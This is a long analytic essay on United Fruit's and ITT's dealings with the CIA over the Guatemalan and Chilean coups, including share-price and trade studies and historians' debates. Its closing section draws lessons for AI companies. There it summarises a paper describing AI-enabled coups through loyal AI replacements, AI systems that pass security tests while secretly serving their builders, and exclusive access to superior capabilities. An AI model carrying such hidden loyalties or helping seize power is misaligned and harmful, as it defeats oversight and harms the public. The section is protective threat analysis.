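The third reform, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, grew out of cases like those against Helms and Berrellez. It requires defendants to give notice before trial of any secrets they expect to reveal. The judge then decides in private which of them the defence needs. Prosecutors may offer a summary or an admission in place of a secret document. If the judge refuses, they can appeal immediately, whereas Robinson's prosecutors had no ordinary way to appeal before the end of the trial.

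The act stops a defendant from surprising the government with secrets in the courtroom. It does not force the government to disclose them, but a judge may still dismiss the charges if it refuses. The act might have prolonged the case against Berrellez. But if Wall really had evidence that CIA officers had arranged the false testimony, a fair judge would probably have let him use its substance, and the government would have faced much the same choice between disclosing secrets and risking dismissal.

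### Guatemala's longer silence

The American public learned of ITT's offers eighteen months after the company made them, and of its payments after five years. The first large release of CIA files on Guatemala, about 1,400 pages, came in 1997, 43 years after the coup. The State Department published a fuller volume in 2003, by which time most of the people a committee might have questioned were dead.

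Reporters had suspected United Fruit from the start. Szulc recalled that during the 1954 invasion the company's Boston headquarters was an excellent source for journalists, who could follow the fighting from there almost hour by hour. He was writing nineteen years later, and the company could have got its news from its own employees in Guatemala. Still, his account suggests that United Fruit was better informed once the invasion began than its complaints about Washington gossip imply. But Szulc wrote that nobody had been able to document such cooperation between companies and the CIA before the ITT hearings.

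Historians know more about ITT's role than United Fruit's largely because of luck. Anderson obtained ITT's papers, and Church had the power to subpoena more. United Fruit had no comparable leak and never faced a comparable inquiry. If ITT's memos had stayed private, historians might now be guessing at names that reviewers had removed from the records on ITT, as they do with United Fruit.

A newspaper columnist and two groups of Senate investigators, who had taken no part in the operations, exposed the companies. Some government officials already knew about them. The CIA, the American ambassador in Santiago and Kissinger each knew at least part of what ITT was doing in 1970, and State Department officials had probably known who was backing the Guatemalan rebels in 1952. None of them exposed the companies, and they would have had to explain their own conduct if they had.

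## What share prices show about companies and secret coup plans

The CIA, United Fruit and ITT could keep their dealings out of the newspapers, but the companies' share prices were public every trading day. Both companies stood to gain from a friendlier government. If people who knew of a secret plan to install one bought shares, or tipped off others who did, the price should have risen before the public had reason to expect a coup. Three economists looked for such rises and found them for United Fruit but not for the American companies in Chile.

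### The companies and the dates

Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, studied CIA attempts to change governments that had taken property from publicly traded companies, in cases where the planning papers are now public. Five countries qualified: Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile. The study includes one company for Guatemala, United Fruit, and six for Chile: ITT, Cerro, Bethlehem Steel, General Tire, and the copper companies Anaconda and Kennecott.

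The economists took their dates from timelines based on CIA papers and official inquiries. A date counted if a head of government, a minister or the head of an intelligence agency approved a coup, or if a government set aside at least $1 million for one. They also included cancellations, which should have made the shares fall, and the secret killing of the Congo's prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. This gave them 22 dates. The four for Guatemala are the approval and the halting of PBFORTUNE in 1952, and two approvals of PBSUCCESS, on 9 December 1953 and 19 April 1954. The four for Chile are Nixon's order of 15 September 1970 and three later grants by the 40 Committee.

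A company that had lost most of its assets had more to gain from a coup than one that had lost a few. The study therefore measures each company's exposure by dividing the value of its assets in the country by the total value of its shares before the hostile government came to power. In Chile, exposure was 67 percent for Anaconda, 16 percent for Kennecott and 4 percent for ITT. United Fruit's exposure in Guatemala was 15 percent.

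### Measuring an abnormal return

Shares go up and down for many reasons, so economists subtract the change they would have expected anyway. What remains is the abnormal return. If R is the actual return on a given day and N the expected one, then

AR = R − N

and the cumulative abnormal return over *k* days is the sum

CAR = AR₁ + AR₂ + … + ARₖ

Dube and colleagues estimated N from how the company's shares usually responded to four things: the return on the whole market, and the differences in returns between small and large companies, between shares that are cheap and expensive relative to book value, and between shares that had recently done well and those that had done badly.

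Suppose a government has seized assets worth 20 percent of a company's market value, and a president secretly approves a coup on Monday.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual return | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Expected return | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | −0.2% | 1.0% |
| Abnormal return | 0.6% | −0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The shares have risen by 2 percent more than expected. Dividing this by the exposure of 0.2 gives 10 percent, the implied rise for a company with all its assets seized. The study does both steps in a single regression and reports its main results scaled to such a company, so they are much larger than the actual movements of most of the shares.

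### What happened to the shares

The abnormal return for a fully nationalized company averaged 9.4 percent over the four days beginning with a secret authorization, and reached 13.4 percent over 16 days. Average exposure to nationalization was 18 percent, so the typical company's abnormal return over the four days was less than 2 percent.

| Country | Companies | Secret dates | Four days after a secret date | First day of the new government |
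|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1 | 3 | 7.4%* | 7.0% |
| Guatemala | 1 | 4 | 16.5%* | 22.7%* |
| Congo | 1 | 5 | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Chile | 6 | 4 | 1.7% | 6.1%* |
| Cuba | 11 | 6 | −1.4% | −5.5%* |
| Average of countries | | | 9.4%* | 10.0%* |

The percentages are for a fully nationalized company. An asterisk marks results that would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. The last column for Cuba gives the return at the end of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion.

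United Fruit's shares rose by about 2.4 percent in the four days after an authorization. They gained another 3.4 percent on Monday 28 June 1954, the first trading day after Árbenz resigned. They seem to have fallen during the invasion, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Dube and colleagues attribute the fall to the junta that followed Árbenz, which did not support returning the company's land. But any fall came before Árbenz resigned on Sunday evening, and the shares rose on the junta's first day. Investors may instead have doubted that the invasion would work.

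In Chile's case, share prices showed no clear change after the dates linked to secret coup plans, even after 16 days, but they did change after the coup. The study quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anaconda's shares rose by 7/8 of a dollar to 22 7/8, about 4 percent, on news of the revolt. Investors evidently thought the coup was good for the copper companies, but the prices show no sign that anyone had bought shares on secret knowledge of American plans.

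However, this is weak evidence that nothing leaked. The 40 Committee's three grants paid for parties, private groups and propaganda, and the committee had not approved a coup on any of those dates, so even a fully informed trader might have seen no reason to buy. A leak would also have been hard to detect in ITT's share price because so little of the company was in Chile. If ITT's shares had responded as strongly as United Fruit's did, relative to exposure, they would have risen by only 0.7 percent over four days, which is less than they commonly moved in a single day.

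Dube and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of an effect in Cuba. American hostility to Fidel Castro may have been so public that traders learned nothing new from a secret approval, or traders may have expected the operations to fail. Both are reasonable, but the economists could not show that either was right. The Cuban sample includes United Fruit and ITT, and each had a larger share of its value at stake in Cuba than in Guatemala or Chile.

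### Before the coup and at the coup

The study estimates that, on average, about three-quarters of companies' stock gains came before the coups took place. The figure was two-thirds for Guatemala and 55 percent for Chile. The economists estimated the return over the 13 days from one authorization, compounded it by the number of authorizations minus cancellations, and compared the result with the return on the new government's first day.

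The comparison is much less reliable than the four-day result. The individual 13-day estimates for Guatemala, Chile and the Congo are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Chile's 55 percent comes from compounding a return of 1.8 percent four times, though the true return could easily have been zero. The averages across countries are more reliable, but they can't show how much of United Fruit's gain came early.

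### Testing the result

With so few events, the results could be due to chance. Dube and colleagues tested this by comparing each four-day return with ordinary four-day returns from before any trouble with the government. If the secret dates were unrelated to returns, about 11 of the 22 returns should have beaten the median, but 18 did. Eight were in the top tenth, compared with about two expected by chance. United Fruit's returns beat the median on all four of its dates and were in the top tenth on three.

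They also tried to make the effect disappear:

- Controlling for public events and for *New York Times* coverage reduced the average return from 9.4 to 7.2 percent.
- Leaving out every day on which the paper named both the country and its leader raised it to 12.5 percent, although this removed two-thirds of the data and the whole of the Congo.
- Similar companies in the same industries showed no effect.
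- Moving the dates forward or backward by between 5 and 40 days produced no significant result.
- When a government called off a plot, the shares of a fully nationalized company fell by 11.7 percent in four days.

The last of these is especially persuasive, because general enthusiasm for the companies' shares would not explain a fall at the right moment. Another test, on trading volume, is less convincing, because its estimate for Chile, taken literally, would mean that trading in Anaconda's shares rose about thirtyfold after a secret date.

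The study's main weakness is that all its positive results come from three companies, one each in Iran, Guatemala and the Congo. Chile and Cuba supply 17 of the 20 company-country pairs, and neither shows an effect. Because the study weights every country equally, the three companies' share prices on twelve dates produce the entire average effect.

The study uses so few dates that an error in any of them matters. It dates the CIA director's approval of PBFORTUNE to 18 August 1952, but the State Department's documents show him approving the aid on 9 September. It also omits the Psychological Strategy Board's approval of PBSUCCESS on 12 August 1953, though the Bananera seizure on the same day would have made any share-price reaction hard to interpret.

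The April 1954 date has a worse problem, because the State Department presented its formal claim for almost $16 million on United Fruit's behalf on 20 April, one day after the secret approval. The claim was good news for shareholders and falls inside the four-day window. The study's list of public events, in the online appendix by Dube and colleagues, omits the claim and dates the seizure at Tiquisate to February 1954, a year late. The newspaper controls might not account for the claim either, since an article about it need not have named Árbenz.

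Slate, describing an earlier draft of the study, reported that United Fruit's shares rose 3.8 percent in a flat market in the week Eisenhower gave full approval. The column calls the operation PBFORTUNE, but Eisenhower approved only PBSUCCESS, so the figure probably refers to the week he approved that operation. The Guatemalan result doesn't depend entirely on that week, because three of the four dates were in the top tenth, including at least two of the other three.

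The estimate of United Fruit's exposure is also doubtful. The economists divided a claim of $19.35 million by the 234,000 acres taken at Tiquisate, but that sum matches the company's valuation of both seizures, which covered 408,000 acres. They also seem to have counted the company's railways in every country, when only about 14 percent were in Guatemala. Correcting both would cut the exposure from 15 percent to about 6. The shares' 2.4 percent rise would not change, but the estimated gain for a fully nationalized company would increase from 16.5 percent to more than 40, and the average for the five countries from 9 percent to about 15. The evidence that the shares moved is therefore stronger than the evidence for the headline number.

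### Who could have traded

The study makes it likely that secret information reached the stock market in at least some of these cases, but it does not identify the buyers. According to Slate, the economists asked the Securities and Exchange Commission who had been trading on the relevant days, but could not get the names through a freedom of information request.

Company insiders could plausibly have traded on the secret plans, especially in 1952. If United Fruit was lending PBFORTUNE a ship, some of its employees would have learned within a day or so that the State Department had stopped the shipment. But officials, exiles, their friends and anyone they talked to could also have traded. Dube and colleagues accept that the information may have reached traders without passing through the companies.

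By 1954 an investor could also have heard the gossip about the CIA's plans that United Fruit's representatives heard on Capitol Hill. That would still be a leak, but it would not mean that the company was working with the CIA.

The prices show that investors expected companies to profit from a coup, which gave the companies a reason to lobby, but they don't show that any company caused one. Dube and colleagues say they cannot tell whether such incentives were decisive for American officials. They found that the companies' shares had not been falling in the 20 days before an authorization, so the CIA was probably not responding to a recent drop in their value. That doesn't rule out older grievances, such as United Fruit's loss of its land at Tiquisate.

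### American exports after CIA interventions

Share prices show only what investors expected for particular companies. In *Commercial Imperialism*, Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013) asked whether American business in general sold more abroad after the CIA had helped a foreign leader. They used trade data for 166 countries from 1947 to 1989 and marked every year in which a country had a leader the CIA had installed or was secretly helping to stay in power. Fifty-one countries had at least one such year. Chile counts from 1964 to 1970, under Frei, and from 1973 to 1988, under Pinochet.

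They then compared each country's imports from the United States in marked and unmarked years, allowing for worldwide changes over time, income, changes of leader, democracy, Soviet interventions and the costs of trade. Relative to the size of the economy, imports from the United States were about 34 percent higher in the marked years (a difference in logarithms of 0.293). Total imports did not change, so American goods replaced other countries' goods. Exports to the United States did not rise.

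Government purchases seem to explain most of the increase. Where government spending was about 8 percent of the economy, the increase was 10 percent, and where it was 28 percent, the increase was 37 percent. The increase was also largest in industries where American firms were least competitive, which looks more like governments buying American goods to please Washington than like freer trade between the two countries. Freer trade should have helped the strongest American exporters most. American aid and loans also rose, but they accounted for at most 16 percent of the increase.

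The study's results depend on how Berger and colleagues classified each leader. They treat Pinochet as installed by the CIA, which goes further than the Church Committee's findings on 1973. They think lobbying is the most likely explanation for these sales, but they could not observe companies asking for them. Berger and colleagues agree with historians who see fear of Communism as the main reason for the interventions, though they allow that economic motives played some part, particularly where a government was nationalizing foreign companies.

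Other researchers doubt that there was much commercial benefit. They studied American "foreign-imposed regime changes" in Latin America in *No Business Like FIRC Business* (2015), and argued in Good Authority that the instability after an intervention reduces trade between the two countries. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of cases, since more than half of the marked years in Berger and colleagues' study involve leaders whom the CIA supported but had not put in power. That can't be the whole explanation, because Berger and colleagues found similar effects for leaders the CIA had installed.

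If the study is right, the main winners were American manufacturers selling to foreign governments. United Fruit sold fruit from its Guatemalan plantations in the United States, and the study found no increase in American imports from countries after interventions. It also found no increase in American direct investment, although a company that only got its old land back would not have counted as a new investor.

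## What the cases have in common, and whether companies led the government

United Fruit and ITT both stood to gain from a friendlier government abroad, and both asked Washington to help them get one. Each company's dealings with the CIA changed a good deal over time, so comparing four episodes is more useful than comparing two countries.

| | United Fruit, 1952 | United Fruit, 1953–54 | ITT, before the 1970 vote | ITT, September 1970 to 1973 |
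|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to the company | Labour disputes, then the land reform of June | Loss of nearly three-quarters of its Guatemalan land | Loss of Chiltelco if Allende won | The same; Chile took over Chiltelco's management in 1971 |
| Route of access | Corcoran, to the CIA director | Corcoran, until the CIA told its staff to avoid him | McCone, an ITT director who had run the CIA | McCone, other executives and a meeting with the secretary of state |
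| What the company offered | Rebels to support; probably transport and information | Nothing documented | $1 million for the CIA to spend | Another $1 million; later an 18-point plan against Allende |
| What the agency accepted | The rebels, and probably the other help | Nothing documented | No money, but it advised ITT on making its own payments | No money, but it collected ITT's political reports |
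| Who could refuse | The State Department, which stopped the plot | The president and the Psychological Strategy Board, who approved the operation | The CIA, which refused the money | The White House, which rejected the plan, and ITT, which declined to squeeze Chile's economy |
| Who exposed it | The State Department, by publishing CIA papers in 2003 | Guatemala's government accused the company in 1954, without proof | The Church Committee, in 1975 | Jack Anderson in 1972, then the Senate |
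| What the company gained | Nothing | Its land back, with a 30 percent tax on profits | Nothing | Roughly the $92.5 million it claimed for Chiltelco |

Both companies relied on a former government official, but the two men achieved very different things. At the very start of the 1952 plot, Corcoran recommended the rebels whom the CIA then agreed to arm. ITT was never that closely involved. The CIA refused to distribute ITT's money, and ITT later declined a larger role that the CIA proposed.

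The CIA's needs explain much of this difference. In 1952 it had rebels to supply, doubtful authority and little money for the job, and United Fruit had ships, a port and managers all over Central America. In 1970 ITT mainly offered cash, which the agency already had. The CIA did accept help from ITT that was harder to get: reports from the company's staff, and payments to a candidate whom official policy forbade the agency to support.

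The companies were most involved in the operations when the government was undecided. The State Department had approved the 1952 plot only "by inference", and in the summer of 1970 the 40 Committee wanted Allende to lose but would not back anyone against him. After Washington committed itself, in August 1953 and again on 15 September 1970, the CIA had its own money and orders and needed the companies less. This pattern suggests that a company can most influence a covert operation early, before officials have decided whether to act. But four episodes are too few to establish a rule, and the names missing from the Guatemalan files may hide a larger role for United Fruit in 1954.

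The last row of the table also shows why profiting from a plot is poor evidence of involvement in it. United Fruit probably took part in one plot but gained nothing from it. The company recovered its land through another plot, in which its involvement is unproven.

### The historians' dispute over Guatemala

*Bitter Fruit* (1982), by the journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, is the best-known case against United Fruit. It argues that the company played a "decisive" part in the coup, because Eisenhower's officials would probably have ignored Guatemala if United Fruit had not exaggerated the Communist threat. Its evidence includes Bernays's press campaign and the company's many friends in government. It also reports that before PBSUCCESS began, Allen Dulles promised a senior United Fruit official that the next government would protect the company's interests.

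Kirkland, in a study of American military attachés, summarizes the book as arguing that the main motive for PBSUCCESS was to protect United Fruit's investments. That is a different claim, because a company could be decisive without its property being the motive. It could alarm officials who did not care about its land, and they could then overthrow a government out of a sincere fear of Communism. Much of the evidence that historians use against Schlesinger and Kinzer concerns motive, so it leaves this possibility open.

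Richard Bissell, who worked on PBSUCCESS as an assistant to Allen Dulles, wrote in his memoirs, *Reflections of a Cold Warrior* (1996), that he "never heard Allen Dulles discuss United Fruit's interests". He was well placed to hear such talk, but he was defending an operation he had helped to run, and Dulles could have made a promise without telling him. Documents from June 1954 are stronger evidence for Bissell's view than his recollection. They show Dulles discussing the company twice, both times as a political problem. He wanted to delay the antitrust suit so that it would not help Árbenz, and he wanted Castillo Armas to declare his independence from United Fruit. Adolf Berle, a former diplomat who advised the government on Latin America, was less absolute than Bissell. He told the Costa Rican leader José Figueres that he had expected Washington to protect American rights, including United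 Fruit's, but that the company's interests were "secondary to the main interests".

Richard Immerman's *The CIA in Guatemala* (1982) was the first account of the coup based on archives. Immerman agreed with Schlesinger and Kinzer that Guatemala was not a Soviet threat, but he argued that U.S. officials misunderstood the situation because they could not tell a nationalist from a Communist. He described Árbenz as a middle-class reformer whose land reform was meant to prevent Communism.

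Piero Gleijeses thought the officials had understood more than that. For *Shattered Hope* (1991) he interviewed Árbenz's widow and leading Guatemalan Communists, who told him that Árbenz had never formally joined the party but had come to share many of its ideas. The party helped draft Decree 900 and hoped running it through local committees would make the peasants more radical. An American intelligence estimate of May 1953 had warned of this. Gleijeses found no sign that Moscow controlled the Guatemalan Communists, or even took much interest in them. According to Cullather, who draws on his work, the Soviet government approached Árbenz's government once, to buy bananas. The sale fell through because Guatemala could not ship the fruit without United Fruit.

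Gleijeses concluded that United Fruit's influence was greatest in the 1940s, when American diplomats knew almost nothing about Guatemala, and declined as the embassy learned more. In his afterword to Cullather's book, he attributed the coup to anti-Communist "paranoia, not economic imperialism". He also criticized Eisenhower's officials, calling their indifference to what happened to Guatemalans "wanton criminal negligence".

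Two pieces of Gleijeses's evidence are weaker than they look. The first is a remark, often repeated by writers on the coup, that the former Communist leader José Manuel Fortuny made to him: the Americans "would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas". Fortuny had no first-hand knowledge of the debates in Washington, and by his account his own small party was the main target. The second is a warning by a State Department official in late 1953, which the Foreign Service Journal quotes from Gleijeses's book. The official called the land reform a "powerful propaganda weapon" and feared that Guatemala's neighbours would admire a successful struggle "against the upper classes and large foreign enterprises". He was worried about the whole region rather than United Fruit's profits, but that worry included the safety of foreign companies.

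Cullather takes a position between the two sides. In his account, the CIA was more alarmed about Guatemala than the State Department was, and American companies "played only a contributing role in shaping policy". He even suggests that Washington was using United Fruit. He writes that in May 1951 the State Department blocked an antitrust suit because it would weaken the company when the United States needed it, and he takes this as a sign that Truman's government was encouraging the company to take a hard line. However, the memorandum he cites is dated 22 May 1953, when Eisenhower was president, and the Planning Board advised against the suit ten days later. Cullather has probably dated the episode two years too early, in which case it is evidence about Eisenhower's officials rather than Truman's.

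He has better evidence that Communism mattered more to the CIA than land did. American aid officials thought Decree 900 was moderate and compared it to reforms that the United States was sponsoring in Japan and Formosa. In 1952 the CIA had a worldwide program to encourage small landowners, and in one country it organized 15,000 peasants into study groups that set up credit unions. The agency evidently didn't object to breaking up large estates in general, but it did object to Communists getting the credit. But those other reforms didn't take a large American company's land, so the comparison doesn't rule out concern for United Fruit.

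An essay published by the College of Wooster takes the opposite view, arguing that officials' fears of Communism were largely unfounded while the threat to American business was real, and that the coup therefore had more to do with business than the usual account suggests. But people often act on mistaken fears, and the secret estimates of 1952 and 1953 show that officials did fear Communism.

Other historians attach less importance to Washington. Kirkland notes that Jim Handy attributes Árbenz's fall mostly to causes inside Guatemala. Handy found that many officers disliked the land reform and the rural unrest it caused, and that some were plotting by early 1954. If Árbenz would have fallen anyway, neither the company nor the CIA was decisive. But the officers who gave way in June also feared an American invasion, so their own grievances are hard to separate from American pressure.

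### Krasner and Maurer on American property abroad

In *Defending the National Interest* (1978), the political scientist Stephen Krasner studied American policy toward foreign investments in raw materials over much of the twentieth century to distinguish the government's aims from those of business. He reasoned that when officials and companies wanted the same thing, the outcome could not show who was leading, so he gave the most weight to cases where they disagreed. In 1919, for example, President Wilson refused to send troops to protect American property in Mexico, although investors asked him to.

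Krasner concluded that officials consistently put broad foreign policy aims first, secure supplies second, and competitive markets and low prices last. After 1945, every case he studied in which the United States was prepared to use force, openly or covertly, involved keeping Communists out of power. He thought officials pursued this aim so single-mindedly that they harmed American interests, above all in Vietnam.

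The antitrust suit against United Fruit fits his ranking well, since a case about competition was delayed until Árbenz had gone. In Chile, too, officials sometimes acted against business interests. The CIA paid for Frei's campaign in 1964 although it expected him to restrict companies further.

Krasner also found that power depended on who had to act. Companies could often frustrate a policy that needed their cooperation, because officials could not force them to invest. They were much less successful at getting the government to use force for them, because the White House and the State Department controlled that decision. ITT's experience in September 1970 closely matches this finding. The White House could not make the company pull its technicians out of Chile, but ITT also failed to get the White House to take its million dollars.

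A Marxist could accept most of this. In one version of the theory, the state protects capitalism as a whole and will sacrifice a particular company to do so, which would explain why John Foster Dulles was willing to sue United Fruit while the CIA was overthrowing Árbenz. Krasner answered that a state rationally defending capitalism would not have fought a war in Vietnam that did so much damage to American society. Neither Guatemala nor Chile helps settle the argument, because both operations did American society little harm.

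In *The Empire Trap* (2013), the economic historian Noel Maurer gives investors a larger role. He argues that they drew Washington into protecting their property early in the twentieth century, when doing so took little effort. Each intervention made it harder to refuse the next investor, even when officials could see that helping would damage American strategy. Through the 1970s, by his account, economic sanctions or covert action almost always got expropriated American companies at least the market value of their property. Washington broke this pattern only when international arbitration gave presidents an excuse to let investors press their own claims.

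The Hickenlooper amendment of 1962 illustrates Maurer's argument. After a Brazilian state seized one of ITT's telephone companies, ITT lobbied Congress for a law to deter such seizures. Over the Kennedy administration's objections, Congress required the president to suspend aid to any country that took American property and did not move toward compensation within six months. The companies had helped to remove some of the president's freedom not to act, though they could not order him to act.

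Maurer's theory explains the economic side of American policy toward Chile better than Krasner's, because Washington made compensation for the copper companies a condition of debt relief. But winning compensation doesn't prove that investors were in charge. Officials may have wanted to discourage expropriation in general, whichever company had lost its property.

### Peru and Bolivia

Peru's case suggests that the loss of American property was not enough to bring about a coup. On 9 October 1968, six days after seizing power, General Juan Velasco's military government took over the International Petroleum Company, a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey (later Exxon). It refused to pay compensation and claimed that the company owed Peru $690 million for oil it had extracted illegally. Over the next few years, Velasco nationalized American sugar estates and mines, opened relations with the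 Soviet Union, and bought Soviet tanks.

Nixon treated Velasco far more gently than he treated Allende. He avoided formally applying the Hickenlooper amendment and sent a negotiator, though his officials quietly held up loans and aid. In February 1974 Peru agreed to a settlement worth about $150 million, paid partly to companies directly and partly to the American government to divide among them. Peru insisted that none of the money was for the oil company, but the State Department then gave Exxon more than $20 million of it. Velasco's own officers removed him the following year, but Washington is not known to have tried to overthrow him.

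Peru is an unusually close comparison with Chile. The same president and national security adviser dealt with both countries in the same years, and Standard Oil was larger than ITT. ITT also lost its telephone business in Peru, but it negotiated good terms. The clearest difference is that Allende was a Marxist who governed with the Communist Party, while Velasco was a general who kept Communists out of his cabinet. This supports Krasner's view of coups. The loans that Washington held up and the money it obtained for Exxon support Maurer's view of pressure.

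Another possible explanation is that Velasco was harder to overthrow. The CIA's usual method was to turn the army against the president, but in Peru the army ran the government. Nixon may also have been reluctant to take on another opponent in the region. But there is no sign that he planned a coup in Peru and gave it up as impractical, whereas in Chile he ordered one even though it was unlikely to succeed.

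The U.S. government did not always do what Standard Oil wanted before the seizure, either. It had withheld aid from Peru's elected president, Fernando Belaúnde, over the company's long dispute with his government. In 1966 the assistant secretary of state, Lincoln Gordon, eased the pressure, although company officials wanted it to continue.

Bolivia makes a more surprising contrast with Guatemala, because the United States aided its revolutionary government. In April 1952 a nationalist party, the MNR, came to power in an armed uprising that defeated the army. That October it nationalized the three largest tin companies, and on 2 August 1953 President Víctor Paz Estenssoro signed a land reform. Ten days later, the Psychological Strategy Board approved the operation against Árbenz. Eisenhower's government had just agreed to buy Bolivia's tin, and it soon sent emergency food. Within a few years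 American aid was paying for a large part of the Bolivian budget.

The same officials financed one Latin American revolution while they were overthrowing the leaders of another. They saw Bolivia's MNR as a barrier to Communism, and its leaders encouraged this view by promising compensation for the mines and keeping their distance from the local Communists. Árbenz refused to drop his Communist allies. Bolivia also depended heavily on selling tin to the United States, so Washington could influence its government without a secret army.

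However, Bolivia is a weaker test of company influence than Peru. The tin companies belonged mainly to three Bolivian mining dynasties, and Americans held only a minority of the shares in the largest. Bolivia had no company like United Fruit, with a Boston headquarters and friends in Congress, to complain about the new government. Schlesinger and Kinzer could reasonably answer that this was why Washington judged the MNR so calmly.

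### How companies shaped what officials believed

That answer points to a kind of influence that Krasner's method can miss. He compares what officials wanted with what companies wanted, and takes the officials' beliefs as given. But companies can shape those beliefs when officials rely on them for information about a distant country. In the 1940s American diplomats in Guatemala knew little about the country, while United Fruit knew a great deal. Gleijeses may be right that the company's influence later declined, but any suspicion it had encouraged among officials could have persisted.

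Officials can also treat a company's troubles as evidence about the government that causes them. Cullather writes that State Department officials counted President Arévalo's treatment of American companies, especially United Fruit, among the signs that Guatemalan nationalism had gone too far. They also believed that Communists were exploiting this nationalism. A strike at Tiquisate could therefore look like a warning about Communism even to an official with no interest in the banana business. United Fruit encouraged this view. Its public relations director told audiences that whenever they read "United Fruit" in Communist propaganda, they could "readily substitute 'United States'".

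The company's people may have believed this themselves. Moulton (2023) quotes a United Fruit official telling the company's head, Samuel Zemurray, that "Communism and not the United Fruit Company is the problem". Zemurray already knew the company's side of the quarrel and did not need to hear propaganda. If the company and the government both sincerely held this view, neither had to deceive the other, and it is very difficult to say which persuaded the other.

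United Fruit also helped create some of the conditions that officials were reacting to. According to Cullather, Árbenz began with modest plans, and resistance from Washington and the company led him to adopt a more radical program and look for allies who supported it. Washington then treated those allies as proof that its fears were justified. Cullather also blames American companies, particularly United Fruit, for setting off a failed revolt at Salamá in March 1953. About 200 men from nearby banana plantations seized the town and held it for 17 hours. In the arrests that followed, the CIA lost all its contacts inside Guatemala. The defeat left Eisenhower's officials with no organized opposition to work with inside the country, which made an invasion by exiles more attractive.

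Historians can say roughly how much difference lobbying could have made, but not how much it did make. If officials would have acted against a government with probability *p* without any lobbying, then lobbying can have raised the chance by at most 1 − *p*. If *p* was already 0.9 by the summer of 1953, United Fruit could have added no more than 10 percentage points. If it was 0.3 in early 1952, the company could have added up to 70. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody can observe how Washington would have treated Árbenz if United Fruit had never operated in Guatemala. But because the limit depends on how likely officials already were to act, evidence that Eisenhower's officials had made up their minds does little to clear the company of influence under Truman.

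ITT had less room to influence Washington over Chile than United Fruit had over Guatemala. Washington had already paid to defeat Allende in 1964, six years before Geneen made his offers, so ITT very probably did not persuade Nixon's government to oppose him.

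## What the cases suggest about AI companies and security agencies

An obvious answer to the fear that an AI company might help someone seize power is that the government would find out and stop it. Guatemala and Chile give some reason to doubt that answer. The CIA did find out what United Fruit's lobbyist and ITT's chairman had in mind, and it worked with both of them. Put step by step, the argument is:

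1. People expect a state to detect a company that helps to seize power, and to stop it.
2. In these cases, parts of the American state were the companies' partners.
3. So an agency's knowledge of a plan does not ensure that the agency will oppose it.

The expectation is reasonable even for coups abroad. Since 1794, American law has forbidden private military expeditions against countries at peace with the United States, so a company that sent rifles to Castillo Armas on its own would have risked prosecution. But in 1952 the CIA itself was arranging to send him arms.

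The claim about partners is strongest for 1952, when the CIA agreed to arm rebels whom United Fruit's lobbyist had recommended, and for the summer of 1970, when CIA officers advised ITT on getting money to Alessandri. Both efforts failed. There is little evidence of a partnership with either company in June 1954 or September 1973, when the two presidents fell, so the cases don't show a company and an agency bringing down a government together.

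The conclusion that knowledge does not ensure opposition still holds, because one agency that knew of a plan and helped with it is enough to prove it. The State Department also knew about the 1952 plot but stopped it, so knowledge does not ensure help either. Officials' actions depended on whether they wanted the outcome and how much they feared exposure.

CIA officers advised ITT because they too wanted Allende to lose. They would ordinarily have no such reason to welcome a plot against their own president, so the Chilean case doesn't imply that a security agency would help a company against the agency's own government. The danger is greater if the president is trying to hold power illegally. The agencies would then be taking orders from the plotter, and a company that supplied them might think it was filling an ordinary government contract. Neither case is an example of this, though Nixon's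 order of September 1970 shows that a president can give the CIA a task and keep it secret from the State and Defense departments.

### Coups abroad and at home

The United States was overthrowing foreign governments, which is easier than overthrowing its own would be. Guatemalan officers gave way partly because they feared an American invasion, and no foreign power could frighten the American army in the same way. Most Americans also had little reason to resist a coup in Guatemala City, since it did them no harm they could see. An unlawful seizure of power in Washington would take away their votes, and the judges and legislators who lost their authority would know who had taken it.

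AI companies would also contribute different things. United Fruit and ITT had money, access and information, much of which the CIA could get elsewhere. An AI company could supply software that breaks into computer networks, searches a whole population's messages for signs of dissent, or does the work of an agency's staff. The CIA needed United Fruit's ships less once it had its own budget and aircraft, whereas an agency that could not build a leading AI model would still need the company that did. This dependence would give the company more power to refuse, but would also make it much more useful if it agreed.

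### Doing without soldiers and clerks

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why the automated staff might matter most. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper. It starts from the fact that anyone who seizes power has always needed a lot of help. Davidson's interview about the paper, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), also begins with how people stage coups without AI.

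Castillo Armas could not win until the Guatemalan army refused to fight. In October 1970 the CIA's contacts with Chilean officers did not produce a coup, partly because the army's commander opposed one. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would have far fewer people to win over, and fewer who could expose the plot.

The paper describes three ways in which AI systems more capable than people could make a coup easier:

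- **Loyal replacements.** A head of state or a military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalties.** The leaders of an AI project build systems that pass security tests but secretly serve them, and that act on this loyalty once the army or the government has come to depend on them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have sole use of far superior abilities in weapons design, planning, persuasion or cyberattack, and use them to gain power until they can take the rest.

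A company and an agency would have most reason to work together on the last of these routes. The company would have the strongest cyber model, while the agency would have targets, legal authority and a habit of secrecy. The paper recommends that companies enforce rules against misuse, test their models for hidden loyalties and share access among several bodies. It also recommends that governments supervise the leading AI projects and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. The CIA's conduct in 1970 suggests that security agencies should not do this supervision alone, because they may support the coup themselves.

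*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI might lead to catastrophe, argues that anyone who predicts permanent harm from concentrated power must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain well why soldiers and officials would no longer be a check, since machines would replace them. It is less obvious why courts, legislatures and rival companies would also fail, at least before AI systems are much more powerful than the people trying to control them.

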